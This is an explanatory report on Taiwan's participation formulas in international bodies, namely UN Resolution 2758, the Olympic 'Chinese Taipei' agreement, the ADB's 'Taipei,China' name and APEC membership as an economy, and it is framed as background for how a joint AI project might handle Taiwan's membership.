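# How Taiwan takes part in international bodies, and what a joint AI project could borrow

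## Why Taiwan takes part in international bodies under special terms

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people whose government formally calls itself the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC), the government in Beijing, has never controlled the island but claims it as Chinese territory. Most states have diplomatic relations with Beijing and only unofficial ties with Taipei. As of August 2025, a dozen countries recognised the ROC, according to *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service.

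Taiwan belongs to dozens of international bodies. It is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional economic forum, and its athletes compete at the Olympic Games. It takes part under participation formulas, which are negotiated sets of terms that fix its name, legal category and route of admission, the people it may send and the symbols it may show. Taiwan stays outside bodies where the parties have not agreed on a formula, such as the police organisation Interpol. Hanns Günther Hilpert argues in a chapter of Börjesson and Chen's *Taiwan and International Organizations* (2024) that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC matters strategically to global supply chains. Governments that set up a joint AI project, a body through which they would build, supply or control advanced AI together, would therefore have to decide whether Taiwan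 could join and on what terms.

### Two governments and one seat

The Qing Empire ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. Revolutionaries toppled the Qing in 1911 and founded the Republic of China (ROC) on the mainland the following year. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the American, British and ROC leaders said that the territories Japan had taken from the Chinese, including Taiwan, should be returned to the ROC. The Potsdam Declaration reaffirmed this in 1945, and that October the ROC accepted the surrender of Japanese troops on the island and took control of it. In 1949 the Communists won the civil war on the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC), and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan. This outline follows the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025).

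Both governments then claimed to be the only government of China, and both regarded Taiwan as part of it. But the UN had one seat for China, with a permanent place on the Security Council, and the ROC had held it since 1945. In November 1949 Zhou Enlai, the PRC's premier, sent the UN a telegram demanding that it revoke the ROC delegation's rights. The ROC kept the seat for another 22 years, with American support.

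By September 1971 the PRC had enough votes to take China's seat at the UN. The United States tried to save the ROC's place with two draft resolutions. The first would have made expelling the ROC an "important question", which needs a two-thirds majority under the UN Charter, but the General Assembly rejected it. The second, on "dual representation", would have seated the PRC while keeping the ROC. It never came to a vote because the Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 on 25 October, by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions.

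In a single operative sentence, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (1971) restored the PRC's rights, accepted its delegates as the only people entitled to speak for China there, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", who was then the ROC's president, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". It does not name Taiwan or the Republic of China. It also does not address who owns the island, who speaks for its people, or whether a delegation from Taipei could attend UN meetings in a lesser capacity.

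Other bodies followed at very different speeds. Interpol kept the ROC as a member for another 13 years, as Antonina Luszczykiewicz-Mendis and Patrick Mendis note in Börjesson and Chen. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) never removed it but, at Beijing's request, changed the member's name from "Republic of China" to "Taipei, China". The Central American Parliament, a regional assembly outside the UN system, made Taiwan a permanent observer in 1999, then voted in 2023 to expel it and invite the PRC instead. Beijing has persuaded governments to cite Resolution 2758 when expelling Taiwan from non-UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the 1971 resolution applied only to the UN and related organisations.

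### Beijing's argument and the replies to it

Beijing argues that Resolution 2758 settled who represents China, Taiwan included, and that Taiwan is part of China. It concludes that Taiwan may take part in international bodies only with Beijing's consent. The fullest official statement of this argument is *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The argument rests on the one-China principle, Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it and that the PRC is its sole legal government.

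The ministry treats 1949 as a change of government within one continuing state whose borders did not move. On this view, the new government inherited all of the old one's rights, including the right to represent Taiwan abroad, and the General Assembly confirmed this in 1971.

Taipei and Washington do not dispute that the PRC holds China's seat at the UN, but they deny that this gives it the right to represent Taiwan. In September 2026, Taiwan's foreign ministry pointed out that the 150 words of Resolution 2758 never mention Taiwan, and said that only the island's elected government can represent its people in the UN system (張, 2026, *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*). A US defence law for the 2023 fiscal year includes a similar finding, that the resolution does not give the PRC "the right to represent the people of Taiwan". A resolution introduced in the Senate in 2025 (U.S. Congress) adds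 that the UN General Assembly meant to decide which government would hold the China seat and did not address Taiwan's ultimate political status.

Beijing has an explanation for why UN Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan. The foreign ministry argues that the drafters could not have written "the government of the Republic of China", because that government had lost its authority to act for China in 1949, or "the Taiwan authorities". Either phrase would have conceded a standing that, in Beijing's view, Taipei did not have. The ministry also cites the failure of dual representation, which it takes to have ruled out "two Chinas", and the later practice of the UN Secretariat. UN documents use "Taiwan, Province of China", and the UN's legal office has described Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status".

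Beijing claims more than the voting record supports. The dual-representation draft lapsed without a vote. By the ministry's own summary of the debate, the PRC's supporters insisted that the Assembly was only deciding who was entitled to China's seat, not admitting or expelling a member. A decision on that narrow question does not obviously settle title to territory. The Secretariat's opinions are better evidence, but they show how UN officials treat Taiwan today, not what the delegates intended in 1971. That practice may matter more than the resolution's text to anyone trying to get a Taiwanese delegation into a UN meeting.

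**Whether Taiwan is part of China.** In September 2026, Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te said that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 has nothing to do with the island. According to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied by citing the wartime Cairo and Potsdam declarations as proof that Taiwan had returned to China. According to Beijing's position paper, 183 countries have established relations with the PRC "on the basis of the one-China principle".

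Taipei objects that, as a matter of fact, the Republic of China (ROC) and the People's Republic of China (PRC) are not subordinate to each other. The Cairo Declaration also named the ROC as the government to which Taiwan should be returned. To base a PRC legal title to Taiwan on the declaration, Beijing has to claim that the PRC succeeded to everything the ROC held. Taipei rejects that claim because the ROC government still exists and governs the island.

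The United States takes no position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. In its 1978 communiqué with Beijing, it "recognizes" the PRC as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. American officials call this their one-China *policy*, as distinct from Beijing's *principle*. The United States is among the 183 countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing, so not all of them accept the whole principle. Beijing rejects the distinction. Its foreign ministry describes the principle as a basic norm of international relations and calls the idea that Taiwan's status is undetermined a "pernicious falsehood".

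**Whether Beijing's consent is needed.** The UN admits only sovereign states, the position paper continues, and since Taiwan is not one it has no right to send representatives. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office set out the working rules in China Daily's *Q&A* (2025):

- In intergovernmental bodies that only states may join, Taiwan cannot be a formal member. It may attend as an observer or guest after consultation with Beijing and within the one-China framework.
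- In intergovernmental bodies that also admit regions, Beijing accepts case-by-case arrangements, such as "Chinese Taipei" in APEC.
- In non-governmental bodies Beijing is more flexible. The names it lists there are "Taiwan, China", "Chinese Taiwan", "Taipei, China" and "Chinese Taipei".

The office also gave a political condition, that Taipei acknowledge the 1992 Consensus, an understanding from talks in that year which Beijing reads as a shared acceptance of one China. Taiwan was invited to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), from 2009 to 2016. The office says the invitations stopped because the Democratic Progressive Party, in power in Taipei since 2016, refuses to acknowledge the consensus. In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again announced that it did not approve of Taiwan attending. Börjesson and Chen point out that Beijing's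 legal guidelines of June 2024 effectively made it a crime for people in Taiwan to advocate its entry into organisations for sovereign states.

Opponents reply that this does not make consent necessary, because a body that reserves membership for states can still invite others to attend, and nothing in Resolution 2758 gives one member a veto over those invitations. The US State Department took this position in March 2025, when a spokesperson said the resolution "does not preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation" in the UN system. Under the previous administration, the department's spokesman said "No, it does not" when VOA, the US government's broadcaster, asked whether the resolution endorsed China's claim to sovereignty over Taiwan.

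Since 2024, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have passed motions that also challenge Beijing's reading. On 7 October 2026, the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on EU–China relations that rejected China's efforts to restrict Taiwan's participation in international organisations, according to Focus Taiwan's *EU lawmakers vote to reject Chinese pressure on Taiwan's global role* (2026).

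Beijing replies that the earlier invitations prove its point, because they followed consultations with it. It adds that Taiwan loses nothing substantial, because Taiwanese experts can join the WHO's technical work and receive its emergency information under arrangements Beijing has approved.

Beijing's claim is largely accurate as a description of what happens in UN agencies. Taiwan attended when Beijing agreed and stopped attending when Beijing objected. This pattern reflects Beijing's influence and does not establish a legal rule. Luszczykiewicz-Mendis and Mendis trace the influence to Chinese nationals in senior UN posts and to pressure on non-governmental groups, which may lose access to the UN unless they write "Taiwan, Province of China" on their websites. In 2020 and 2021 Beijing blocked accreditation for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The parliamentary motions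 have not reversed any of this. National parliaments cannot bind an international secretariat, so their motions at most make it harder for Beijing to call its reading a consensus.

### What the United States supports

The United States has taken no position on sovereignty over Taiwan since 1979. Since 1994 it has supported Taiwan's membership in organisations that do not require statehood. Where membership is not possible, it encourages "meaningful participation", which means joining in meetings and work without a member's seat. Congress put much of this policy into law in the TAIPEI Act of 2019, since amended. The act makes it US policy to advocate membership for Taiwan in every body that the United States belongs to and that does not require statehood, and observer status in "other appropriate international organizations".

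Section 4(d) of the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that governs unofficial US relations with Taiwan, bars anyone from reading the Act as grounds for excluding or expelling Taiwan from "continued membership" in international organisations, including financial institutions. The section only governs how the Act is interpreted and does not oblige the US government to oppose an expulsion, though it is often read as a stronger promise. The words "continued membership" cover only seats Taiwan already holds.

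The boundary between the two kinds of support is not always clear. Only "countries" can join the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the State Department does not recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state. The House of Representatives nonetheless passed the Taiwan Non-Discrimination Act to make the US governor of the IMF "vigorously support" Taiwan's admission. The act became law in December 2025, according to *NDAA Strengthens U.S.–Taiwan Security Ties; Taiwan Non-Discrimination Act Enacted* (2025), a notice from FAPA, a Taiwanese-American advocacy group. A companion bill, the Taiwan International Solidarity Act, would direct the United States to oppose attempts to settle Taiwan's status through the language and procedures of international organisations. It was still waiting for a Senate vote in May 2026, according to FAPA's *Taiwan's WHA Exclusion Shows Urgent Need for Taiwan International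 Solidarity Act* (2026).

The United States also works with Taiwan outside formal membership, through the Global Cooperation and Training Framework. The programme began in 2015 and runs workshops where Taiwan shares its expertise with officials from other countries. Australia, Canada and Japan now help run the programme through their unofficial offices in Taipei. In 2024 it held 21 workshops in 17 countries.

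Several meetings between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in 2026 raised doubts about whether this policy would last. Xi apparently wanted Washington to move from "not supporting" Taiwan's independence to "opposing" it. *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), an analysis from the American think tank FPRI, reports that Trump did not make that change at the first summit, but it finds US commitments increasingly uncertain. After the White House talks in September, the American ambassador in Beijing said that policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Even the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026), reported Trump saying again in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States "does not support" independence.

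### The parts of a participation formula

Of the special terms, the name attracts the most attention. A senior official told the Taipei Times (2017) that the government prefers, in descending order, "Republic of China", "Taiwan (ROC)" and "Taiwan". "Chinese Taipei" and the long WTO name come last.

Taiwan's *legal category* is the kind of entity it counts as under a body's rules. It is a member economy in APEC and a separate customs territory in the WTO, which means it has full autonomy over its external trade. These categories let Taiwan hold rights and accept duties without requiring other members to call it a state.

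*Route of admission* here means both the procedure that lets Taiwan in and who can reverse it. A government that has acceded to a treaty keeps its place until someone takes formal steps to remove it, while one that depends on a yearly letter from an official can lose its place if the letter doesn't arrive.

The rules on *representatives* limit whom Taipei may send. Taiwan's president does not go to APEC summits. Its envoy to the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 was Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, who shook hands with Trump as the leaders gathered for the group photograph. Vincent Chao, a deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council, also attended. It was a rare trip to China for such a senior Taiwanese official, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

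*Symbols* are the flag, anthem and emblem. They matter most in sport, where spectators see them.

The terms of Taiwan's participation, such as its name and membership status, are separate, so negotiators can trade one against another. In the WTO, for example, Taiwan is a full member, but under one of the names it likes least.

A formula may come with more or fewer rights, depending on Taiwan's rank in the body. A *member* votes, speaks and can usually hold office. An *associate* joins in a body's regular work but has a limited vote or none. An *observer* may attend and usually speak, but does not vote. A *guest* attends a particular meeting at the invitation of whoever presides over it, as when the president of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) invited Taiwan to that agency's assembly in 2013. Taiwan has not been invited to the ICAO assembly since. It has also lost its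 observer's place at the World Health Assembly and at the Central American Parliament. Its memberships of the WTO, APEC and the ADB have lasted, but it lost its seat at Interpol, so even full membership does not guarantee a lasting place.

### How many bodies, and under which names

*Foreign Affairs*, a Taiwanese government overview written around the end of 2023, lists full membership in 45 intergovernmental organisations and subsidiary bodies, and observer or other status in 28 more. These are the latest official totals, and they are somewhat generous because a committee of a larger organisation counts as a separate entry. The observer list, for example, includes committees of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich economies. According to the overview, Taiwan still seeks meaningful participation in the WHO, ICAO, Interpol and the UN's climate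 convention.

The most detailed official breakdown of the names Taiwan uses dates from 2017. Foreign ministry records reported by the Taipei Times covered 37 organisations, both governmental and non-governmental. Taiwan took part as "Taiwan" in seven of them, as "Republic of China" in five, and under other names in the remaining 25.

| Name | Examples of bodies |
|---|---|
| Republic of China | Asian Productivity Organization; Central American Bank for Economic Integration |
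| Taiwan | International Cotton Advisory Committee; Egmont Group (financial intelligence units); World Vegetable Center |
| Chinese Taipei | APEC; the Olympic movement; the WTO, as a short form |
| Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | WTO, as the full name |
| Taipei, China | Asian Development Bank |

Taiwan's terms in a body depend partly on when the body was founded. Lo Chih-cheng, a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party, told the newspaper that the older bodies often had founders that recognised the ROC, as nearly every country in Central and South America once did. Taiwan's government helped found others, including the World Vegetable Center. Organisations founded after Taiwan joined APEC have generally copied the "Chinese Taipei" model. Lo also thought that a body's subject makes a difference, because Beijing has little interest in joining some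 bodies.

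## The name "Chinese Taipei" and the Olympic agreement

Taiwan's athletes have competed at every Olympic Games since 1984 as "Chinese Taipei". The International Olympic Committee (IOC), the non-governmental body in charge of the Games, introduced the name in a 1979 resolution. Taiwan's Olympic committee accepted the name in an agreement signed in Lausanne in 1981, and APEC later adopted it.

### Taipei's refusal to compete as "Taiwan"

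After 1949, two Olympic committees, one in Taipei and one in Beijing, each claimed to run sport in all of China, and neither would compete alongside the other. Taipei's athletes stayed away from the 1952 Games and Beijing's from the 1956 Games, and Beijing's committee left the IOC in 1958, according to *Taiwan in the Olympics* (Chu, 2024). In 1959 the IOC stopped recognising the Taipei committee because it did not control sport on the mainland. The IOC soon recognised it again as the Republic of China Olympic Committee, but only if its athletes competed as "Taiwan" or "Formosa", an old European name for the island. They could keep the Republic of China's flag and anthem. At the opening ceremony of the 1960 Rome Games, the team displayed a banner reading "under protest". Taipei kept campaigning until the IOC agreed in 1968 to let its team compete as the Republic of China, which it did in Munich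 in 1972.

Canada, which had recognised the PRC in 1970, refused to admit the team to the 1976 Montreal Games under the ROC's name, flag and anthem. At the last moment Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to allow the flag and anthem if the team did not use the name. Chiang Ching-kuo, then the ROC's premier, insisted on all three, and the team withdrew.

Taipei repeatedly turned down the name "Taiwan" in these years. Catherine Lin, a diplomatic historian who read the foreign ministry's files, described several of the offers in the Taipei Times. In May 1978 the treasurer of the world athletics federation wrote to Taiwan's athletics association that it would have a clear right to remain a member under that name. He warned that if both sides claimed to govern sport in all of China, most members would probably back Beijing. The foreign ministry argued in its reports that people on Taiwan were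 no less Chinese than those on the mainland, and that the committee was also responsible for the outlying islands of Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It dismissed "made in Taiwan" labels as merely showing the region of production, like "made in Paris" on perfume. Lin attributes the refusals to the Chinese nationalism of an authoritarian leadership, at a time when the Taiwanese had little say in foreign policy.

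### The Nagoya resolution and the Lausanne agreement

In January 1979 the United States switched recognition to Beijing, whose sports federation was asking to rejoin the Olympics. That April, IOC members meeting in Montevideo chose matching names, "Chinese Olympic Committee, Beijing" and "Chinese Olympic Committee, Taipei". Beijing objected that this created two Chinas.

In October the IOC's executive board met in Nagoya, Japan, and drew up less equal terms. Beijing's committee would be the "Chinese Olympic Committee" and use the PRC's flag and anthem. Taipei's would be the "Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee", and its flag, anthem and emblem had to be "other than those used at present" and acceptable to the board. *Could China stop Taiwan from coming to the Olympic Games?*, by Brownell, a scholar of Chinese sport, reprints the text. The IOC's members approved the terms by 62 to 17 in a postal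 vote, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

Taipei refused the terms and went to court. Henry Hsu, a retired Taiwanese admiral and an IOC member since 1970, sued in Lausanne over the way the IOC had held the vote. Swiss law lets a member of an association ask a court to annul a decision that breaks the association's own rules. According to *Side-Swiped* (Pound, 2015), Lord Killanin, the IOC's president, was furious and tried to have Hsu expelled. Pound, a Canadian IOC member, helped talk him out of it. The IOC afterwards changed its oath so that new members accept its decisions "as not subject to appeal". Pound calls this the "Hsu Amendment" and suspects it was a tacit admission that Hsu had a case.

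A Taiwanese team travelled to the Winter Games at Lake Placid in February 1980, but it refused the new name and did not compete. Neither Taiwan nor the PRC took part in the Moscow Games that summer. Pound thinks their absence may have saved Taiwan, because the IOC did not have to choose between the two committees while the lawsuits were still open.

Juan Antonio Samaranch, who succeeded Killanin that year, offered Hsu a deal. If Hsu dropped the lawsuit and Taipei accepted the Nagoya terms, Taipei's committee would have the same status as all others and design its own flag, emblem and anthem. Samaranch also promised to secure Taiwan's membership of the international sports federations, several of which had removed it in the 1970s, and said another Taiwanese would join the IOC when Hsu retired. Pound assumes the IOC cleared the draft with Beijing, but Beijing did not sign it. Lin describes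 the outcome as an agreement to disagree.

The *Agreement Between IOC, Lausanne and CTOC, Taipei*, dated 23 March 1981, has four short operative clauses. In the first two, the IOC approves the committee's name, flag and emblem. The third entitles the committee to take part in the Games and other IOC activities "with the same status and the same full rights" as any other committee. In the fourth, the IOC agrees to help the committee join or rejoin the sports federations. The clauses do not mention Taiwan's political status or the PRC.

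| | What Taipei gave up | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Republic of China" | "Chinese Taipei", approved in English only |
| Flag | The ROC flag | A committee flag with a plum blossom, the ROC's national flower, around the ROC's white sun and the Olympic rings |
| Anthem | The ROC national anthem | The tune the ROC plays when raising its flag, with new words about sport |
| Place in the alphabet | A place under "China" or "Republic of China" | A place under T, with the code TPE, apart from China's team |
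| Rank | Any claim to represent all of China | The same rights as every other national committee |

The flag and anthem comply with the Nagoya terms, but anyone from Taiwan would recognise both. Pound judges that Beijing got everything it wanted except Taiwan's complete exclusion. He counts the word "Chinese" as a gain for Taipei, whose government still claimed to be the government of China. Many of those who object to the name today do so because of that word.

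### One English name and two Chinese ones

"Chinese" in English can refer to a state, as in "Chinese embassy", or to a culture, as in "Chinese cooking". The IOC wrote the Nagoya resolution in English and French, so nobody had to choose between the two senses. The Chinese language has a separate word for each. *Zhongguo* is the everyday name of the country, while *Zhonghua* is a broader term for the Chinese nation and its culture, and is part of the official names of both the PRC and the ROC. Taipei translated its new name as *Zhonghua Taibei*. Beijing preferred *Zhongguo Taibei*, which makes Taipei a place in China.

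For most of the 1980s the difference had little effect, because the two teams met in other countries, where organisers used the English name. But Beijing was due to host the 1990 Asian Games and would have to print and announce the name in Chinese. He Zhenliang, the PRC's member of the IOC, explained Taipei's objection in a biography that Brownell translated. Beijing's committee was already the *Zhongguo* Olympic Committee, so a *Zhongguo Taibei* committee would look like its local branch. He and his colleagues concluded that they could concede the one-character difference because it did not raise the question of "two Chinas".

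A Taiwanese sports official flew to Beijing on 1 March 1989 to ask for talks. The two Olympic committees met twice in Hong Kong, and on 6 April Beijing's committee accepted the name *Zhonghua Taibei*. Eleven days later, a youth gymnastics team from Taiwan arrived in Beijing for an Asian championship. According to the Taipei Times, the gymnasts were the first athletes from the island to compete officially on the mainland since 1949. Team officials checked their clothing and gifts for ROC flags and told them not to sing patriotic songs at banquets.

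The 1989 agreement dealt with sport, and mainland writers still use *Zhongguo Taibei* in other contexts. 中国台湾网's *眼盲心瞎的民进党，这次将“作案目标”对准了亚洲银行* (2026), a commentary on a mainland website about Taiwan, uses that name for Taiwan in both APEC and the Asian Development Bank. A reader could not tell from the Chinese text that the two bodies use different English names for Taiwan.

### Rights that the name did not settle

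The IOC regards the committee the agreement created as a national Olympic committee like any other, but Beijing regards it as a territorial branch of its own committee, comparable to Hong Kong's. Brownell reports that Chinese officials therefore speak of "national *and territorial* Olympic committees".

This affects Taiwan's ability to host events. The Taipei Times reported in 2011 that the Olympic protocol allowed Taiwan to host events as well as attend them. But Beijing has argued that the Taipei committee has no right to bid for the Asian Games or the Olympics. Taiwan instead bid for the World Games, a contest in non-Olympic sports, and Kaohsiung hosted them in 2009. In 2024 the Asian volleyball federation moved a men's under-20 championship from Taiwan to Indonesia. Tao Tien Hsiung cites reports from Iran, in a chapter of Börjesson and Chen, that China had said it could not send a team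 to the island.

The four clauses do not include Samaranch's assurance about a Taiwanese IOC member, but he kept it, and the architect Wu Ching-kuo joined the IOC in 1988. No Taiwanese member succeeded Wu when he retired in 2020, and the IOC still had none as of late 2024.

The date of the agreement mattered because the IOC later narrowed its definition of a country. In 1979 the word "country" in the Olympic Charter, the IOC's rulebook, could also mean a "geographical area, district or territory". In 1997, after the break-up of the Soviet Union produced many new states, the IOC redefined it as "an independent State recognized by the international community". The minutes of a 1996 IOC session record that the change would not apply retroactively, which protected existing committees. Macau had no recognised committee by then and could not get one. A Taiwanese committee applying for the first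 time today would have to meet a statehood requirement.

By contrast, the IOC has strictly enforced the terms on symbols. At the 1988 Winter Games in Calgary, it threatened to disqualify Taiwanese athletes and suspend their committee because the athletes had ROC flags on their helmets. The ban on ROC flags extends to spectators. At the 1996 Atlanta Games, police ejected a Taiwanese student who unfurled one during a table tennis final, relying on small print on the ticket that prohibited the flags of non-participating countries.

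### "Taipei,China" at the Asian Development Bank

In 1966 the ROC helped found the ADB, which lends to poorer countries in the region. When the PRC applied to join in 1983, it said the bank should expel Taiwan. The Los Angeles Times' *Asian Bank Admits China in New Setback for Taiwan*, which covered the end of three years of talks, reported that the PRC later dropped this demand but the parties kept arguing about Taiwan's name. The United States wanted China to join on terms that let Taiwan stay. In March 1984 the Japanese foreign minister, Abe Shintaro, told his Chinese counterpart that "China-Taiwan" would be a favourable solution, according to a record at the Wilson Center (1984).

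The Asian Development Bank introduced the name "Taipei,China", with no space after the comma, when the PRC joined in 1986. English speakers write a city and its country this way, so the name lacks the ambiguity of "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan kept its membership but sent nobody to that year's annual meeting in Manila, according to a British delegate's *Note for the Record* (1986).

Taiwan returned to the Asian Development Bank (ADB) under protest. On 6 April 1989, the day of the Olympic committees' agreement, Taipei's cabinet announced that a minister, Shirley Kuo, would attend the ADB's meeting in Beijing. *Relations between Hong Kong and Taiwan 1989*, a British Foreign Office file, describes this as the first visit by Taiwanese officials to the mainland since 1949. At the ADB's 2002 meeting in Shanghai, the governor of Taiwan's central bank said his delegation would protest every year against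 the name the ADB uses for Taiwan, according to Central Banking's *Taiwan c bank chief protests name change at ADB*. Finance Minister Chuang Tsui-yun asked the ADB to correct the name in May 2025, according to the Taipei Times, and protested again in Uzbekistan in May 2026. By the end of 2025 Taiwan had provided US$1.58 billion of the ADB's capital, the Taipei Times reported.

In June 2026 the finance committee of Taiwan's legislature voted to freeze NT$30 million (about US$950,000) in funding for the bank over the name, until the bank responds and the finance ministry reports back (Garcia, *Legislative committee moves to freeze NT$30m in ADB funding over ‘Taipei,China’ name*, 2026). That was nearly a quarter of the funding Taiwan had proposed to give the bank in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature freezes part of Taiwan's ADB donation over designation*, 2026). Wu Ping-jui, a legislator from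 the governing party, complained that the government promised each year to protest and then paid anyway, and said it should withhold the money until the bank changed the name. Chuang answered that the bank did not treat Taiwan differently in other respects, such as meeting agendas, and that it was more important to keep taking part than to end up excluded. Both remarks are reported in *亞洲開發銀行堅稱“中國台北”,民進黨當局凍結3000萬捐款* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

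The IOC also imposed its name at first, by the postal vote of 1979. But Taipei had a lawsuit that the IOC wanted to end, and Taipei dropped it in exchange for a written guarantee of equal rights and symbols of its own choosing. At the bank, four decades of protests have not changed the name, but they have at least put on record that Taiwan never agreed to it, and Taiwan has not lost its membership over them.

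### The 2018 referendum

On 24 November 2018 Taiwan's voters decided whether to apply to compete as "Taiwan" in all international sports events, including the Tokyo Olympics planned for 2020. The IOC's executive board had written in May that it would not allow a change. Days before the vote it repeated, for the third time, that the 1981 agreement determined the name, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The Global Taiwan Institute's *Beyond Chinese Taipei* (2024) also quotes an IOC warning that a change could "threaten Taiwan's participation in future Olympic Games". The proposal lost, with 54.8 percent voting against.

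This result does not show that voters supported the name. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 67 percent of people in Taiwan saw themselves as primarily Taiwanese and 3 percent as primarily Chinese. Hsiung, who cites these figures, attributes the outcome of the vote partly to indifference and partly to false claims online that Taiwan's athletes would lose their place in all competitions. The Global Taiwan Institute believes that voters preferred competing as "Chinese Taipei" to the risk of not competing. The institute's explanation is more convincing because the IOC itself had raised the possibility of exclusion, though it is unknown whether the IOC would have excluded Taiwan. A yes vote alone could not have changed the name, since the agreement requires the IOC's approval.

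### What a substitute name costs

Defenders of an ambiguous name can argue that it does Taiwan no harm, because Taiwan's rights do not depend on it. Athletes competing as Chinese Taipei won 41 Olympic medals between 1984 and 2024. By Hsiung's count, 177 people from Taiwan held 224 posts in international and Asian sports organisations in 2022. Chuang's defence of staying in the ADB shows that the argument can apply even to an unambiguous name. Each side can also explain an ambiguous name to its own public as it likes, which is probably why both could accept "Chinese Taipei".

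Critics reply that foreign audiences hear only the English. Someone who doesn't know the two Chinese renderings will probably take "Chinese Taipei" for a place in China, and Beijing has an interest in that impression. Brownell wrote before the 2008 Beijing Games that Chinese leaders strongly wanted Taiwan to attend because major sports events were their best chance to show it to the world as a dependent part of China. Hsiung adds that the spread of the Olympic name to other organisations has made it harder for Taiwan to speak anywhere as "Taiwan". A substitute name can also distort the historical record. Both the Hong Kong report and the mainland commentary of June 2026 state that Taiwan joined the ADB in 1966 as "Taipei,China", but the bank introduced that name 20 years later.

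It is plausible that the name misleads outsiders, but there is little evidence for this, since none of these writers measures what foreigners believe. Brownell's evidence concerns Beijing's intentions and the mainland public, most of whom, she thought, would find an opening ceremony without Taiwan unthinkable. Hsiung thinks other countries have become better at telling Taiwan and the PRC apart, despite 40 years of the name's use. Some governments do list Taiwanese people as Chinese. The mainland commentary mentions Danish residence permits and a South Korean online arrival card, but the labels it quotes are "Chinese citizen" and "China (Taiwan)", and it is hard to blame the Olympic name for either.

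There is better evidence that a substitute name is hard to change later. The government that accepted "Chinese Taipei" in 1981 was not democratically elected and wanted the word "Chinese" in its name. The agreement has no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the name. When a democratic Taiwan considered a change in 2018, the IOC treated the matter as closed.

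## APEC: a member that counts as an economy

Taiwan joined APEC under its Olympic name, "Chinese Taipei", in November 1991, at the same time as China and Hong Kong. APEC now has 21 members around the Pacific. Monique Chu's *No Need to Beg China?* (2016), a diplomatic history in The China Quarterly, describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation that Taipei had joined since 1971. In the IOC, which is not a governmental body, agreement on a name and symbols had been enough. In APEC, Taiwan's ministers would sit beside ministers whose governments did not recognise theirs, so the members also needed a word for Taiwan that did not imply it was a state.

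### The word "economy"

APEC calls its members "member economies". They take part because of their economic ties to the region, whether or not the other members regard them as states. The Seoul APEC Declaration (APEC, 1991) opens participation, in principle, to economies that have strong economic links in the Asia-Pacific and accept APEC's objectives. Its 14 paragraphs refer to those taking part as "economies" and "participants", never as states or countries.

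If a body admits only states, admitting Taiwan means calling it a state. APEC's membership criteria concern trade, and nobody disputed that Taiwan traded heavily with the region. Japan or the United States could therefore agree to admit Taiwan without changing its position on who owned the island, and China could take part alongside Taiwan without conceding that Taiwan was a country.

Hong Kong made the word "economy" easier to accept. In 1991 it was a British colony, due to return to China in 1997. It had its own customs service and currency but had never been a state, so calling a member an "economy" could not imply that it was one.

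Beijing can also point to Hong Kong, which is now part of the PRC and still a member, to show that an APEC economy can be a region of China. Taipei can answer that the other 19 members are all states. Membership alone proves neither point, which is probably why both governments could accept the term "economy".

APEC avoids the language of statehood elsewhere too. It calls its annual summit the Economic Leaders' Meeting, so nobody has to attend as a head of state. The 1991 joint statement lists Chinese Taipei under T, between Singapore and Thailand, as at the Olympics. Taiwan's envoy sat between the same two members at the Shenzhen summit 35 years later, according to *APEC峰會今登場 施振榮與習近平、蒲亭握手致意* (許, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public television.

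Taiwan takes part in meetings as a full member. The declaration commits APEC to consensus and to "equal respect for the views of all participants", so Taiwan can hold up a decision as China can. New members need the agreement of all existing ones, including Taiwan. The declaration has no procedure for expelling a member. If members treated expulsion as a decision about participation, it would also require consensus, and Taiwan could block its own removal. The ROC could not block its removal by the UN General Assembly in 1971.

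According to the declaration, any participant that wants to host ministerial meetings should have the opportunity to do so. Taiwan has never hosted the annual ministers' meeting or the leaders' summit.

Beijing gave up relatively little by accepting Taiwan as an equal in APEC. The members consult and issue declarations, which are not treaties and do not bind them. A body that made binding rules would have raised harder questions, such as who could sign for Taiwan and whether its signature implied statehood.

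### Admission, 1989 to 1991

Twelve governments attended APEC's first meeting, in Canberra in November 1989. China, Taiwan and Hong Kong did not take part. The Chinese army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square five months earlier, and the organisers had no agreed way to seat China and Taiwan together.

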